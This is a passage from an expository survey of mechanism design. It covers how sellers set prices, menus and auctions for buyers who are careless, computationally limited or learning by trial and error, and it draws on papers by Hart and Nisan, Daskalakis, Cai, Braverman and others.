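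An auction has the same weakness, because choosing a bid means choosing from a long menu of winning chances and payments. Suppose two bidders with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 both bid 90 percent of their value in a second-price auction. Each loses less than 0.005 in expected payoff, but expected revenue falls from 0.333 to 0.300.

### Sharing the profit with the buyer

A seller who slightly misjudges buyers' values can run into the same trouble even when buyers choose perfectly. If keen buyers value quality at 1.99 instead of 2, the better version gives them a surplus of 0.48 and the cheap one 0.495, so they all switch to the cheap one. *Sellers with misspecified models* (Madarász and Prat, 2017) proposes a remedy for sellers whose model of their buyers is slightly wrong. The seller works out the menu that would be best if the model were right, then gives the buyer a fixed share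 of the profit on each item, so more profitable items get bigger discounts.

The working paper *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (2010) proves a bound on the seller's loss. Scale profit so that the seller can make at most 1 on any sale. Suppose each real buyer resembles some buyer in the seller's model, and the two never differ by more than δ in what they would pay for any product. Their preferences between two products then differ by at most 2δ. If the seller discounts each product by a share τ of its profit, a real buyer will choose a less profitable product than the matching buyer in the model only if the discount they lose by switching is at most 2δ. The switch therefore costs the seller at most 2δ/τ, and the discount itself costs at most τ. The total, τ + 2δ/τ, is smallest at τ = √(2δ), where it equals 2√(2δ).

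This argument compares the discounted menu with the profit the seller expected from the model. Applying it a second time bounds the gap between the model's best menu and the truly best one, so the total loss is at most 4√(2δ). If δ is 0.0002, the seller gives back 2 percent and loses at most 0.08. If the seller's model is right but the buyer is careless, one round is enough, with ε in place of 2δ.

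In the example with two qualities and ε = 0.05, a share of 2/15 is just large enough to keep every buyer on the intended choice. It gives prices of 0.45 and 3.30 and a profit of 0.65, slightly less than the 0.683 from the tailored cuts. But one rule sets both discounts, so the seller doesn't have to work out which buyers are tempted by which items.

Madarász and Prat also show that simpler corrections fail. In a version of their example with convenient numbers, buyers' tastes t are uniform between 0 and 2, and production is free. Everyone values a generic product at 1. The seller can also make a tailored product for any taste y between 1 and 2, worth t − 2|y − t| to a buyer with taste t. The best menu sells the generic product at 1 and each tailored product at y, which earns 1.25.

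Now suppose the seller has surveyed tastes only at steps of 0.01 and offers tailored products only for those. A buyer with taste 1.505 values product 1.50 at 1.495, which is less than its price, and buys the generic one instead. So does every buyer between two surveyed tastes, and profit drops to 1. A finer survey wouldn't help, since almost everyone would still fall between two steps. Taking the same amount off every price wouldn't help either, because these buyers would still prefer the generic product. But if the seller gives buyers back 2 percent of its profit on each sale, product 1.50 costs 1.47 and the generic one 0.98. The buyer with taste 1.505 now gains 0.025 from product 1.50 and 0.020 from the generic one, so he buys product 1.50. Profit recovers to about 1.21.

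When goods cost nothing to make, sharing profit is the same as cutting every price by the same percentage. Hart and Nisan (2025), in *The Root of Revenue Continuity*, prove a general result about such cuts for a seller with any number of goods and one buyer who adds up their values. Let W be the average amount by which values must move to turn the seller's prior into the true one. The best revenues under the two priors, R and R′, then satisfy

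|√R − √R′| ≤ √W.

If a menu would earn 0.25 under the seller's prior and W is at most 0.0001, cutting every price by 2 percent guarantees revenue of at least 0.24 under the true prior. This holds even if the menu is long and the seller fitted it too closely to a small sample of buyers.

*Menu-size Complexity and Revenue Continuity of Buy-many Mechanisms* (2020) finds that if buyers may purchase as many of the menu's options as they like, the seller has a revenue guarantee that doesn't depend on how widely values range. No such guarantee is possible for unrestricted menus, even if each buyer wants only one item.

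### From nearly truthful to exactly truthful

Computer-designed auctions for several items are often only approximately incentive compatible. The software may have rounded the bidders' values or trained on a finite sample, so some bidders can gain a little by lying. A mechanism is ε-incentive compatible if no bidder, whatever their value, can gain more than ε on average by misreporting it. Its revenue is calculated as if every bidder told the truth, including those who could gain by lying. How much of that revenue depends on bidders passing up small gains?

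*The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (2018) sets out a theorem for one buyer that Noam Nisan found around 2005. The seller multiplies every price by 1 − √ε and lets the buyer choose freely. Switching to an option that was cheaper by more than √ε now loses the buyer more than √ε × √ε = ε in discount, which outweighs any gain from switching. If the original mechanism earned R, the new one earns at least (1 − √ε)(R − √ε). For R = 0.25 and ε = 0.0001, that bound is 0.238. For ε = 0.05 it is only 0.02, so the theorem is useful for repairing rounding errors but guarantees almost no revenue from buyers as careless as those in the first example.

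With several bidders the discount isn't enough, because one bidder's switch changes what the others can expect. Two later papers cover this case when bidders' values are independent. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) gives a conversion that a computer can carry out in reasonable time. It loses revenue on the order of n√ε with n bidders, provided that values lie between 0 and 1 and bidders can stay out. The conversion in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) keeps welfare at least as high as before and loses at most ε in revenue for each possible type of each bidder, where a type is everything that determines what the bidder would pay for each outcome. With two bidders of ten types each and ε = 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.002.

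The seller first finds the types that would prefer another type's deal. If the envy runs in a circle, the seller passes the deals around the circle until every type in it is satisfied. Otherwise, the seller lowers the envious type's price, along with the price of any type that would then envy it.

Those price cuts can add up. Suppose there are 100 equally likely types of buyer and 100 items. Buyer 1 wants only item 1 and values it at 1 cent. Every other buyer j values items j and j − 1 at j cents each and the rest at nothing. If the seller charges j cents for item j and each buyer j takes item j, the seller earns 50.5 cents on average. But every buyer except the first could save a cent by taking item j − 1 instead. To prevent this without changing who gets what, the seller must charge no more for each item than for the one before it. Item 1 sells for at most 1 cent, so no buyer pays more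 than that.

Conitzer and colleagues use this ladder to show that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of types. But this holds only if the seller must keep the same allocation. If the seller withdraws every even-numbered item, buyers 3 and 4 both take item 3 at 3 cents, buyers 5 and 6 both take item 5 at 5 cents, and revenue averages 50 cents. Every buyer still gets an item they value as much as before.

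Careless conversions can lose far more revenue. Several methods replace each bidder's report with a stand-in drawn from the prior, matching bidders to the stand-ins whose deals suit them best. Cai and colleagues describe a buyer who values an item at 1 with probability 0.999 and at 0 otherwise, facing a seller who charges 1. If the conversion draws 100 stand-ins and always assigns one, then about 90 percent of the time all the stand-ins have the high value, and even a buyer who claims a value of 0 gets the item. That buyer must not lose by taking part, so they can't pay anything on average. High-value buyers could make the same claim, so the seller can charge them no more than about 0.095. Cai and colleagues' conversion avoids this by rarely assigning buyers a deal that would leave them worse off.

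All of these results require the gain from lying to be small for every type. Machine-learning methods usually ensure only that the average gain is small, so a rare type may gain a lot. Conitzer and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds under this weaker condition if all types are equally likely, but that no conversion can achieve the same guarantee in general if they aren't.

The converted mechanisms also rely on buyers choosing exactly. Conitzer and colleagues' method cuts a price only until envy reaches zero, which leaves the buyer indifferent, like the keen buyer at 3.5. A seller who expects careless buyers would have to cut the price further.

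### When worse mistakes are rarer

Assuming the worst may be too pessimistic, since people rarely make every close call against the seller. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, people choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. In the most common version, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(u/μ), where u is its expected payoff and μ measures how noisy choices are. Bidders account for the noise in their rivals' bids when they work out their expected payoffs.

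At a posted price of 1/2, these errors cancel out for the uniform buyer. A buyer with value 0.6 fails to buy as often as a buyer with value 0.4 buys by mistake, so the seller sells half the time and earns 1/4 for any μ. Ties can still reduce profit sharply. In the example with prices of 0.5 and 3.5, even a tiny amount of noise makes each buyer split evenly between their two equally good options, and profit falls from 0.75 to about 0.44. Lowering the prices to 0.45 and 3.40 gives a profit of 0.68 at μ = 0.01.

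Noise also breaks revenue equivalence. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 4 and may bid only 1 or 2, with ties settled by a coin toss. Bidders who optimize exactly bid 2 in both a first-price and a second-price auction, so the price is 2 in each. With μ = 0.5, the two auctions have different equilibria.

| Auction | Chance that a bidder bids 2 | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 87% | 1.98 |
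| Second-price | 89% | 1.80 |

Bidders make slightly fewer mistakes in the second-price auction than in the first-price auction, but the seller earns less. The first-price auction charges the higher of the two bids, so the price falls only if both bidders bid too low, while in the second-price auction one low bid is enough. In an all-pay auction, bidders' mistakes can push total payments above the value of the prize, as Simon Anderson, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt showed in 1998.

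Quantal response explains some laboratory results better than others. In second-price auctions, it predicts both overbids and underbids. Against one truthful rival with a uniform value, bidding 0.1 too much costs the same as bidding 0.1 too little. With more rivals, overbidding costs more, because the highest rival bid is more likely to lie just above a bidder's value than just below it, so the model predicts more underbids than overbids. Kagel and Levin found the opposite. For first-price auctions, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey found in 2002 that the model fitted their subjects' overbidding well once they added risk aversion.

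The seller also has to know the form of the noise to use the model. Madarász and Prat contrast this with their own approach, in which buyers always choose their best option and the seller needs to know only a limit on how far its model might be from the truth.

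## What if finding the best option is too hard for the buyer?

A buyer of many goods may be unable to find their best option, unlike the careless buyers in the last section, who could have found theirs in a short menu but didn't bother. Thirty goods can form more than a billion bundles, and the menu that earns the most may give many of them their own price and include lotteries. A seller who wants a simpler menu has to accept less revenue, and how much less depends on the buyer's values.

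### Why several goods need complicated menus

Suppose a seller has two goods that cost nothing to supply, and one buyer who values the pair at the sum of the two goods' values. Each good is independently worth 1 or 2 to the buyer with equal probability. Sold separately, each good earns 1 on average at a price of either 1 or 2, so the seller earns 2 in total. A bundle of both at a price of 3 sells three-quarters of the time and earns 2.25 on average. Bundling earns more here because the total value is more predictable than the value of each good. *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos, 2013) also gives a case where bundling earns less. If each good is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, separate prices of 1 earn 1 in total, while the best bundle price earns 0.75.

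Often a menu that combines several kinds of offer does better than either.

| Values of the two goods | Separate prices | One bundle | A richer menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 1 or 2 | 2 | 2.25 | No gain |
| Each 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.75 | No gain |
| Each 0, 1 or 2 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.444 (either good for 2, both for 3) |
| Each uniform on [0, 1] | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.549 (either good for 0.667, both for 0.862) |
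| First 1 or 2, second 1 or 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.625 (both for 4, or a lottery for 2.5) |

The lottery in the last row, another example from Daskalakis and colleagues, always includes the first good and adds the second half the time. It is meant for a buyer who values the first good at 2 and the second at 1. That buyer would pay 3 for the pair, but then everyone else could buy the pair for 3 too. The same buyer would pay 2 for the first good alone, and 2.5 with a half chance of the second. Buyers who value the second good at 3 still do at least as well by paying 4 for both. Without a lottery, the seller can't earn more than 2.5 on average.

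### Menu size

Hart and Nisan (2013), in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, measure a mechanism's complexity by its menu size, which is the number of outcomes the buyer can choose from, not counting buying nothing. Each outcome specifies the probability of getting each good and a payment. For a single good, Myerson's posted price has a menu size of one. If a seller sets a price for every possible bundle from k goods, the menu size is 2ᵏ − 1.

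A menu with m options can't earn more than m times the revenue from selling only the full set of goods at the best single price. Everyone who chooses an option priced at s values the full set at s or more, so they would buy the full set for s. Selling only the full set at that price would therefore earn at least as much as that option contributes.

Larger menus can get much of the way to this limit. Suppose 90 percent of buyers want only the first good and value it at 1, 9 percent want only the second and value it at 10, and the remaining 1 percent value each good at 50. If the seller offers only the pair, the most it can earn is an average of 1 per buyer, at a price of 1, 10 or 100. If it instead charges 1 for the first good, 10 for the second and 51 for both, it earns 2.31 per buyer. The buyers who value both goods accept 51 because buying only the first good would leave them the same surplus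 of 49.

The seller's advantage could grow with more groups of buyers, each richer and rarer than the one before and with a different mix of tastes. Without lotteries, though, a seller of two goods can offer only three options, so any separate options for the extra groups must be lotteries. Hart and Nisan prove that when the values of two goods are correlated, the optimal revenue can be any multiple of the revenue from the best bundle price. Since a menu of m options earns at most m times that revenue, no fixed menu size guarantees any positive share of the optimum.

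Menu size is only a rough guide to how hard the buyer's choice is. A seller who prices 20 items separately offers a menu of 1,048,575 outcomes, but a buyer who values a bundle at the sum of its items' values needs to make only 20 easy decisions, one per item. Hart and Nisan therefore also define an additive menu size, which lets the buyer take several entries and gives the same offer a size of 20.

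### What simple prices guarantee

Simple pricing does much better if the goods' values are independent. With two goods, separate prices earn at least 62 percent of the optimal revenue, a bound that Hart and Nisan credit to Hart and Philip Reny. Moshe Babaioff and three colleagues proved in 2014 that, with any number of goods, the better of separate prices and a single bundle price earns at least a sixth of the optimum.

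*On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Simple Mechanisms* (Aviad Rubinstein, 2015, not the Rubinstein behind the decoy prices) gives the intuition for when to bundle and when to price goods separately. When most of the revenue comes from many small and likely gains, their sum is predictable and the seller should bundle. With 100 goods whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, separate prices earn 25, while a bundle at 44.5 sells 97 percent of the time and earns about 43. When the revenue comes from rare events, such as a good that is worthless to most buyers and very valuable to a few, the seller should price each good separately. The guarantee of a sixth covers the worst case. In the table above, the better of the two simple schemes earns at least 92 percent as much as the richer menu.

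A seller can also divide the goods into several bundles. In one of Rubinstein's examples, two goods are each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and two others are each worth 10 with probability 1/10 and 1 otherwise. Selling all four separately or as a single bundle earns 4 on average. Selling the first two together for 3 and the last two together for 11 earns 4.34, and in other examples dividing the goods this way earns almost twice as much as either simple scheme. The buyer's choice stays easy because each bundle is a separate decision, but finding the best division is NP-hard for the seller. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows moderately with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. However, Rubinstein gives an efficient method for finding a division whose revenue is as close to the best as the seller likes.

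Some buyers want only one of the goods, like a traveller choosing a hotel room. The optimal menu for such a buyer can need a number of lotteries that grows exponentially with the number of goods, even if the goods' values are independent and each good has only two possible values. Jin and Lu (2024), in *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer*, prove that setting one price per good earns at least a third of the optimal revenue, up from the previous guarantee of a quarter. The seller picks a threshold and prices each good at the value where its ironed virtual value reaches that threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, a good whose value is uniform on [0, 1] costs 0.7, and one whose value is uniform on [0, 2] costs 1.2.

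The proof treats each good as a separate bidder for a single item. Prices on the goods earn at least as much as posted prices offered to those bidders one at a time in the worst possible order, and Jin and Lu bound the revenue from those sequential offers. The true loss may be much smaller than two-thirds, since in the worst known example the best prices earn about 12 percent less than the best lotteries.

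Selling even a single good can be complicated when buyers' budgets are private. A buyer who values the good highly but has little cash may accept a cheap lottery for it, while richer buyers pay more to get it for certain. Two options are enough if the seller knows the budget, but the optimal menu can be infinite if the seller doesn't. Carbajal and Mu'alem (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of Approximation Mechanisms under Budget Constraints*, find that fairly short menus can come as close to the optimum as the seller likes if values and budgets have an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. Without both limits, no finite menu guarantees any positive share of the optimum, even when value and budget are independent. Most real sellers could name such limits, say a dollar and a million dollars, so the positive result is probably more useful.

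### Moving the hard work to the buyer

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding and running the optimal mechanism is intractable even for one buyer whose values for the goods are independent, with only two possible values for each good. An efficient method would also solve a class of counting problems that almost everyone believes to be hard. Their definition of intractability covers the buyer's computation as well as the seller's, and they give an example that shows why.

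Suppose the seller knows that five goods are worth 34, 29, 23, 18 and 11 to the buyer. There is a small chance that the buyer has a cap, meaning that no set of goods is worth more than, say, 60 to them, but the seller doesn't know whether they do. The optimal mechanism sells everything to an uncapped buyer at full value, and sells a capped buyer the set with the highest total that stays within the cap. The seller can easily achieve this by pricing each good at its value, with a tiny discount so that buyers want to spend as much as they can.

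The capped buyer has to find the best set of goods. Repeatedly taking the most valuable good that still fits gives 34 + 23 = 57, but the best set gives 29 + 18 + 11 = 58. With many goods and large numbers, this problem is NP-hard. If the seller instead asked for the cap and chose the set, it would have to solve the same problem.

A buyer with unlimited computing power would make the seller's work even easier. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a mechanism in which the buyer answers a series of questions to prove to the seller what the optimal mechanism would have done, and pays a large fine if the proof fails. An optimal mechanism may therefore look easy because its designer ignored the buyer's computational limits.

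The difficulty of the seller's own problem depends partly on how the seller describes the prior. With 30 goods that each have two possible values, there are more than a billion possible buyers. If the seller instead has a short list of possible buyers, and their values add up, standard linear programming finds the best menu quickly. *On the (in)-approximability of Bayesian Revenue Maximization for a Combinatorial Buyer* (Collina and Weinberg, 2020) shows that this stops working for only slightly more complicated values, such as when buyers can use some combinations of goods but not others. With k possible buyers, the seller can always earn 1/k of the optimum by targeting the most promising one and charging that buyer's full value for everything, but no efficient method can guarantee much more in general. This is consistent with the guarantee of a sixth, which relies on independent values.

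### Auctions that stop being truthful

Sellers who want to maximize welfare instead of revenue can use the VCG mechanism, which charges each bidder the loss they cause the others. VCG requires the seller to find the best allocation, which is NP-hard when there are many items. An obvious remedy is to use a quick method that finds a good allocation and keep the VCG payments.

*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) uses a deliberately bad method to show how an auction can leave every bidder without a dominant strategy. The method sells one item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Suppose Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid truthfully, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid just below Bob, but Bob would then want to bid below Alice.

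Better methods have the same flaw. Nisan and Ronen prove that a truthful VCG-based auction of several items must sometimes withhold an item from the only bidder who wants it, unless it always finds the best allocation.

Their remedy relies on the fact that, under VCG payments, a bidder's payoff rises and falls with total welfare, measured by the bidder's own true values and the others' reported ones. A bidder therefore gains from a lie only if it leads the seller's method to a better allocation. In a second-chance mechanism, each bidder reports their values and may also submit an appeal, a small program that suggests different inputs for the method. The seller runs the method on the original reports and on every suggestion, then picks the allocation with the highest total value according to the original reports.

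Suppose a bidder values a pair of items at $3 million and each one alone at $1 million, and has noticed that the auction's algorithm often finds a better allocation when they hide their interest in single items. In an ordinary VCG-based auction, they might report zero for the single items, which would sometimes make the allocation worse. In a second-chance mechanism, they can report their true values and put the zeros in the appeal, which the auction uses only when it leads to a better allocation.

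If bidders are truthful, welfare is at least as high as under the original method. Nisan and Ronen claim that truthfulness is "feasibly" dominant, which is weaker than being dominant and means that the bidder doesn't know of any situation in which another action would be better. This holds for bidders who have studied the seller's method but not their rivals' appeals, provided that the seller allows enough computing time for each appeal. It is plausible that bidders haven't studied their rivals' appeals, because there are so many possible appeals, but a bidder who could guess a rival's appeal might still find a useful lie. Nisan and Ronen also suggest that their argument may partly explain why earlier auctions that let bidders improve a provisional allocation did fairly well in experiments by Jeffrey Banks, John Ledyard and David Porter in 1989.

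### When nobody can compute the truthful answer

Posted prices avoid the seller's computational problem. The seller approaches the buyers one at a time, with a price on each remaining item, and lets each take what they like. To get the highest surplus, a buyer must find the set S that maximizes v(S) − p(S), where v(S) is the set's value and p(S) its total price. This is called answering a demand query. It is easy if a set's value is the sum of its items' values, but NP-hard for many buyers with diminishing values, meaning that an item adds less value to a larger set.

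*Implementation in Advised Strategies* (Cai, Thomas and Weinberg, 2019) starts from a simple case in which a buyer may take any k of m items for free. For example, a phone company may choose any 10 of 100 sites for its masts and wants to cover as many people as possible. The offer is truthful in principle, since the company does best to choose its favourite set. But the areas covered by the masts overlap, there are about 17 trillion possible sets, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general. The company may well pick a worse set, and any guarantee that relied on it choosing its favourite no longer applies.

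If buyers and seller can use only efficient methods, no truthful mechanism can guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best value, where m is the number of items. With 100 items, that is a tenth. Yet a company choosing sites can always reach at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage by repeatedly adding the site that covers the most new people.

Cai and colleagues close this gap by assuming less about buyers. The seller gives buyers advice through a program that takes a buyer's values and the set they are thinking of choosing, and returns either that set or a better one. In the phone example, the program would run the simple rule and recommend its result if it covered more people than the company's own choice. A buyer counts as following the advice if they never choose a set that the program would improve. They can still choose a better set than the one recommended, and a buyer who can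 find the best set always follows the advice. Every buyer who follows it gets at least 63 percent of the best coverage.

Advice is harder to write when items have prices, because even guaranteeing a fixed share of the best surplus is NP-hard. Surplus is the difference between two numbers, and a small error in a large value can wipe it out. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the buyer's surplus with what the best choice would give if prices were higher. Their greedy method finds a set S for which

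v(S) − p(S) ≥ ½ · [v(T) − 2p(T)] for every other set T.

The buyer can achieve this in one pass through the items, taking each one that adds at least twice its price to the value of those already taken. The resulting set S has a total price of at most v(S)/2, so the surplus is at least v(S)/2. Each rejected item would add less than twice its price to S, because an item's added value never rises as the set grows. Any set T is therefore worth at most v(S) + 2p(T), so v(T) − 2p(T) is at most v(S), which gives the inequality.

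With this advice, a posted-price mechanism keeps its welfare guarantee up to a constant factor. For m items and buyers with diminishing values, the guaranteed share of the best possible welfare shrinks only like 1/(log log m)³, compared with roughly 1/√m for computationally efficient truthful mechanisms. The gap is enormous when m is very large, but both guarantees are weak from a seller's point of view. With a million items and logarithms to base 2, the better one is about 1/80 of the best welfare, multiplied by a constant that the formula leaves out. Results like these are better evidence about which kinds of mechanism can work than about how much one would earn.

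### Using the buyer's limits as protection

Some researchers have tried to use the buyer's limits to the seller's advantage by making profitable lies hard to find. Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, prove that the seller can adapt any efficient allocation method so that finding a profitable lie is NP-hard, even for a bidder who knows every rival's bid. The adapted method assigns leftover items to bidders who want them and checks whether any single bid is worth more than the whole allocation, which loses no welfare. A bidder can then profit only by steering the method to a better allocation, so a bidder looking for a profitable lie has to work on the same hard problem as the seller.

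They prove similarly that finding a profitable way to split a bid among false names is NP-hard when there are many items. Suppose Bob values two items at 4 together and 1 each, while Ann values the pair at 3 and has no use for one alone. If both bid truthfully, Bob wins both items under VCG. But if Ann bids 10 for each item, using a different name for each, both names win. Each name pays 1, the value Bob would have got from that item alone, so Ann gets the pair for 2.

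Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, go further and argue that insisting on truthful mechanisms can be a mistake. The usual reason for considering only truthful mechanisms is the revelation principle, which assumes that buyers can compute their best strategies. Conitzer (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, gives the full argument, which works as follows for a firm choosing a team.

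Suppose a manager needs a team of a given size. The manager may want one particular team, or may have no favourite and slightly prefer a team in which no two members are friends. A manager with no favourite values a team without friends at 1, while the personnel director values any team that includes friends at 2. The firm can't use payments or lotteries. The best truthful rule gives the manager any team they name. If they name none, the rule must pick a team without friends whenever one exists, because otherwise the manager would falsely name one as their favourite. Finding a team without friends is NP-hard.

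Suppose the firm instead picks a team with friends when the manager names nobody. This rule is easy to run. A manager who can find a team without friends will name it, and the outcome is the same as under the truthful rule. A manager who can't find one gets a team that includes friends, and total welfare is 2 instead of 1.

Othman and Sandholm, in *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, found that a designer can rarely count on such a gain. No mechanism benefits from every possible mistake if even one participant has two types that call for different lies. Suppose type a's best lie is A and type b's is B. If type a says B by mistake, they are no better off, so the designer can benefit only if everyone else prefers the outcome of B to that of A. But if type b says A by mistake, the designer can benefit only if everyone else prefers the outcome of A to that of B, and these can't both be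 true. Othman and Sandholm also point out that a bidder who can't find the best lie may submit their best guess at a good one instead of telling the truth, with unpredictable results.

NP-hardness also gives only weak protection, because it means that some cases are hard, while most of the cases that actually arise may be easy. For example, if all the goods' values are whole dollars and the buyer's cap is below a million, an ordinary computer can find the best set among thousands of goods by keeping a table of the totals it can reach. Sanghvi and Parkes concede that their guarantee covers only the worst case, and Nisan and Ronen criticize the whole approach for the same limitation. In his thesis, Conitzer proves a result about voting that makes it seem unlikely that anyone can design reasonable rules that are usually hard to manipulate.

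The same doubt weakens the case against posted prices. If typical demand queries are easy, buyers can usually find their best set, and posted prices are truthful in practice. Relying on truthful choices is safe only if nearly every case is easy, whereas a seller who relies on lies being hard to find needs nearly every case to be hard. Advice requires neither assumption, because a buyer who can find the best set will choose it and a buyer who can't find it can take the recommended set.

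## Can a seller exploit buyers who learn by trial and error?

A buyer who can't work out the best choice in advance may still learn it from experience if the same sale happens often enough. Search engines and websites sell advertising space in auctions that one advertiser may enter millions of times, and many advertisers leave the bidding to software that adjusts bids based on past results. Such software needs little calculation and no prior or theory of how rivals think. But a seller who knows roughly how the software learns can change prices over time and earn more than the classical benchmark.

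### Regret and learning algorithms

A buyer's regret is the gap between what they earned over many rounds and what they would have earned by making the best single bid every time. A no-regret learner is a buyer whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever prices or rival bids they face. If the buyer's value changes from round to round, the comparison is with the best single bid for each value.

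*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the best-known method, multiplicative weights. The algorithm keeps a running total U of what each bid would have earned so far, and chooses each bid with probability proportional to (1 + ε)^U, where ε is the learning rate. Suppose ε is 1, and a buyer with value 0.7 either accepts or refuses the seller's price in each round. At a price of 0.5, accepting earns 0.2. After ten rounds its total is 2 and its weight is 2² = 4, compared with 1 for refusing, so the buyer accepts 80 percent of the time, rising to 94 percent after twenty rounds. If the price then jumps to 0.9, accepting loses 0.2 per round, but the buyer takes twenty more rounds to become as likely to refuse as to accept.

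With n rounds, k possible bids and payoffs between 0 and 1, a suitable learning rate keeps average regret below 2√(ln k / n). For 100 bids and a million rounds, this bound is 0.0043.

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call an algorithm mean-based if it rarely chooses a bid whose total past payoff is well below another's. Over T rounds, whenever one bid's total trails another's by more than γT, the algorithm chooses the trailing bid with probability at most γ, and γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights and several other standard algorithms are mean-based. Sellers can exploit this property because it predicts what a buyer will do next. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, contrast it with a no-regret guarantee, which describes what the buyer has earned.

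### Do advertisers bid this way?

In *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos examined a week of bidding by nine advertising accounts on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They picked accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, because software probably ran these accounts. They couldn't see what a click was worth to an advertiser, so for each listing (an ad and the search term it bids on) they found the value per click that minimized the advertiser's regret.

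About 30 percent of an account's listings had almost no regret. Regret for the rest was spread evenly between 0 and 40 percent, so on average they earned about a fifth less than the best fixed bid would have. Bids averaged about 60 percent of the inferred value, which is plausible because Bing's auction doesn't reward truthful bidding.

Theorists often cite these results as evidence that advertisers are no-regret learners. The support is partial, because the method assigns each listing the value that makes its bidding look best, and most listings still show some regret. Nekipelov and colleagues think the advertisers behind those listings were still learning. It is also impossible to tell from the data whether the software was mean-based, which a seller would need to know. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) gives more support for the general idea.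 On data from a large search-advertising marketplace, models based on no-regret learning predicted bids better than models based on equilibrium. The no-regret models also matched standard machine-learning forecasts in stable conditions and beat them when conditions changed.

### Free now, expensive later

Braverman and colleagues illustrate the seller's opportunity with one buyer whose value is redrawn every round. The value is 1/4 with probability 1/2, and 1/2 or 1 with probability 1/4 each. The average value is 1/2, so the seller could never collect more than 1/2 per round on average. A fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 earns an average of 1/4 per round, which is the classical benchmark. The seller can always earn this benchmark, because any no-regret buyer soon learns to accept a fixed price whenever it is below their value.

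Suppose the seller gives the item away for the first half of the T rounds and charges 1 in each remaining round. The buyer is mean-based and keeps a separate total for each value. Each total is shown here as if its value came up every round.

| Value | Total from accepting, at halfway | Change per round afterwards | When the buyer stops accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | T/8 | −3/4 | After 2T/3 rounds |
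| 1/2 | T/4 | −1/2 | At the very end |
| 1 | T/2 | 0 | Never |

Everyone pays 1 per round for the T/6 rounds after halfway, which brings in T/6. In the last T/3 rounds, only buyers with the two higher values pay, which brings in another T/6. The seller earns T/3 in total, or an average of 1/3 per round.

A buyer with value 1/2 spends half the rounds paying twice what the item is worth to them and finishes with a net gain of zero. Refusing every time would also have earned zero, so this buyer has no regret. The buyer keeps buying because, as Braverman and colleagues note, they can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a temporary anomaly.

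The same trick works on the buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. If the item is free for a fraction f of the rounds and costs 1 afterwards, average revenue is −f ln f. This is highest when f is 1/e, or about 37 percent, and the seller then earns 0.368 instead of 0.25.

### Taking nearly all the surplus

The seller can do better by offering several options that become expensive at different times. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller can collect almost the full surplus from any mean-based buyer, using one scheme that works for every prior. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to any number of buyers with the same prior. In the single-buyer version of its auction, with values of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 again, the seller divides the rounds into long phases of equal length and offers options with these average prices.

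| Option | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Not offered | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | Not offered | Not offered | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| D | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| E | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered | 1/4 |

An option with an average price of 1 or less is free for the first half of the phase and costs twice that average in the second half. An option that has reached 2 costs 2 throughout the phase.

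A buyer with value 1 gains 3/4 per round from A in phase 1 and 1/2 per round in phase 2. A therefore has the best record when phase 3 begins, so the buyer stays with A and breaks even during that phase. By the end of phase 3, B has had the same two cheap phases and its record matches A's. In phase 4, A costs 2 and B is free at first, so the buyer moves to B just as B's average price reaches 1. The buyer breaks even again, and the pattern repeats with C.

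Similarly, buyers with a value of 1/2 end up with whichever option averages 1/2, and buyers with a value of 1/4 end up with whichever averages 1/4. From phase 3 on, everyone buys in every round and pays their full value on average. The seller gives up some surplus only in the first two phases, so with 100 phases it earns about 0.496 per round.

With several buyers, the seller also has to find out who values the item most, so choosing an option enters a bid in a second-price auction. In the second half of each phase, the winner pays a surcharge of twice the gap between the two highest bids. A buyer with value 1 who beats a bid of 1/2 pays 1/2 in the first half and 3/2 in the second, which again averages 1. For two buyers with uniform values, the seller could collect close to 2/3 per round, compared with 5/12 in the classical optimal auction. Cai and colleagues say their auction is too impractical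 to guide real sellers, and see it as showing how much mean-based buyers could lose.

### Buyers who never overbid

These schemes work only if buyers will bid far more than the item is worth to them. In ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, bidding above one's value never helps, so a sensible buyer can rule out such bids and learn only among the rest. The seller's best option against such buyers is a first-price auction with a reserve price that falls over time.

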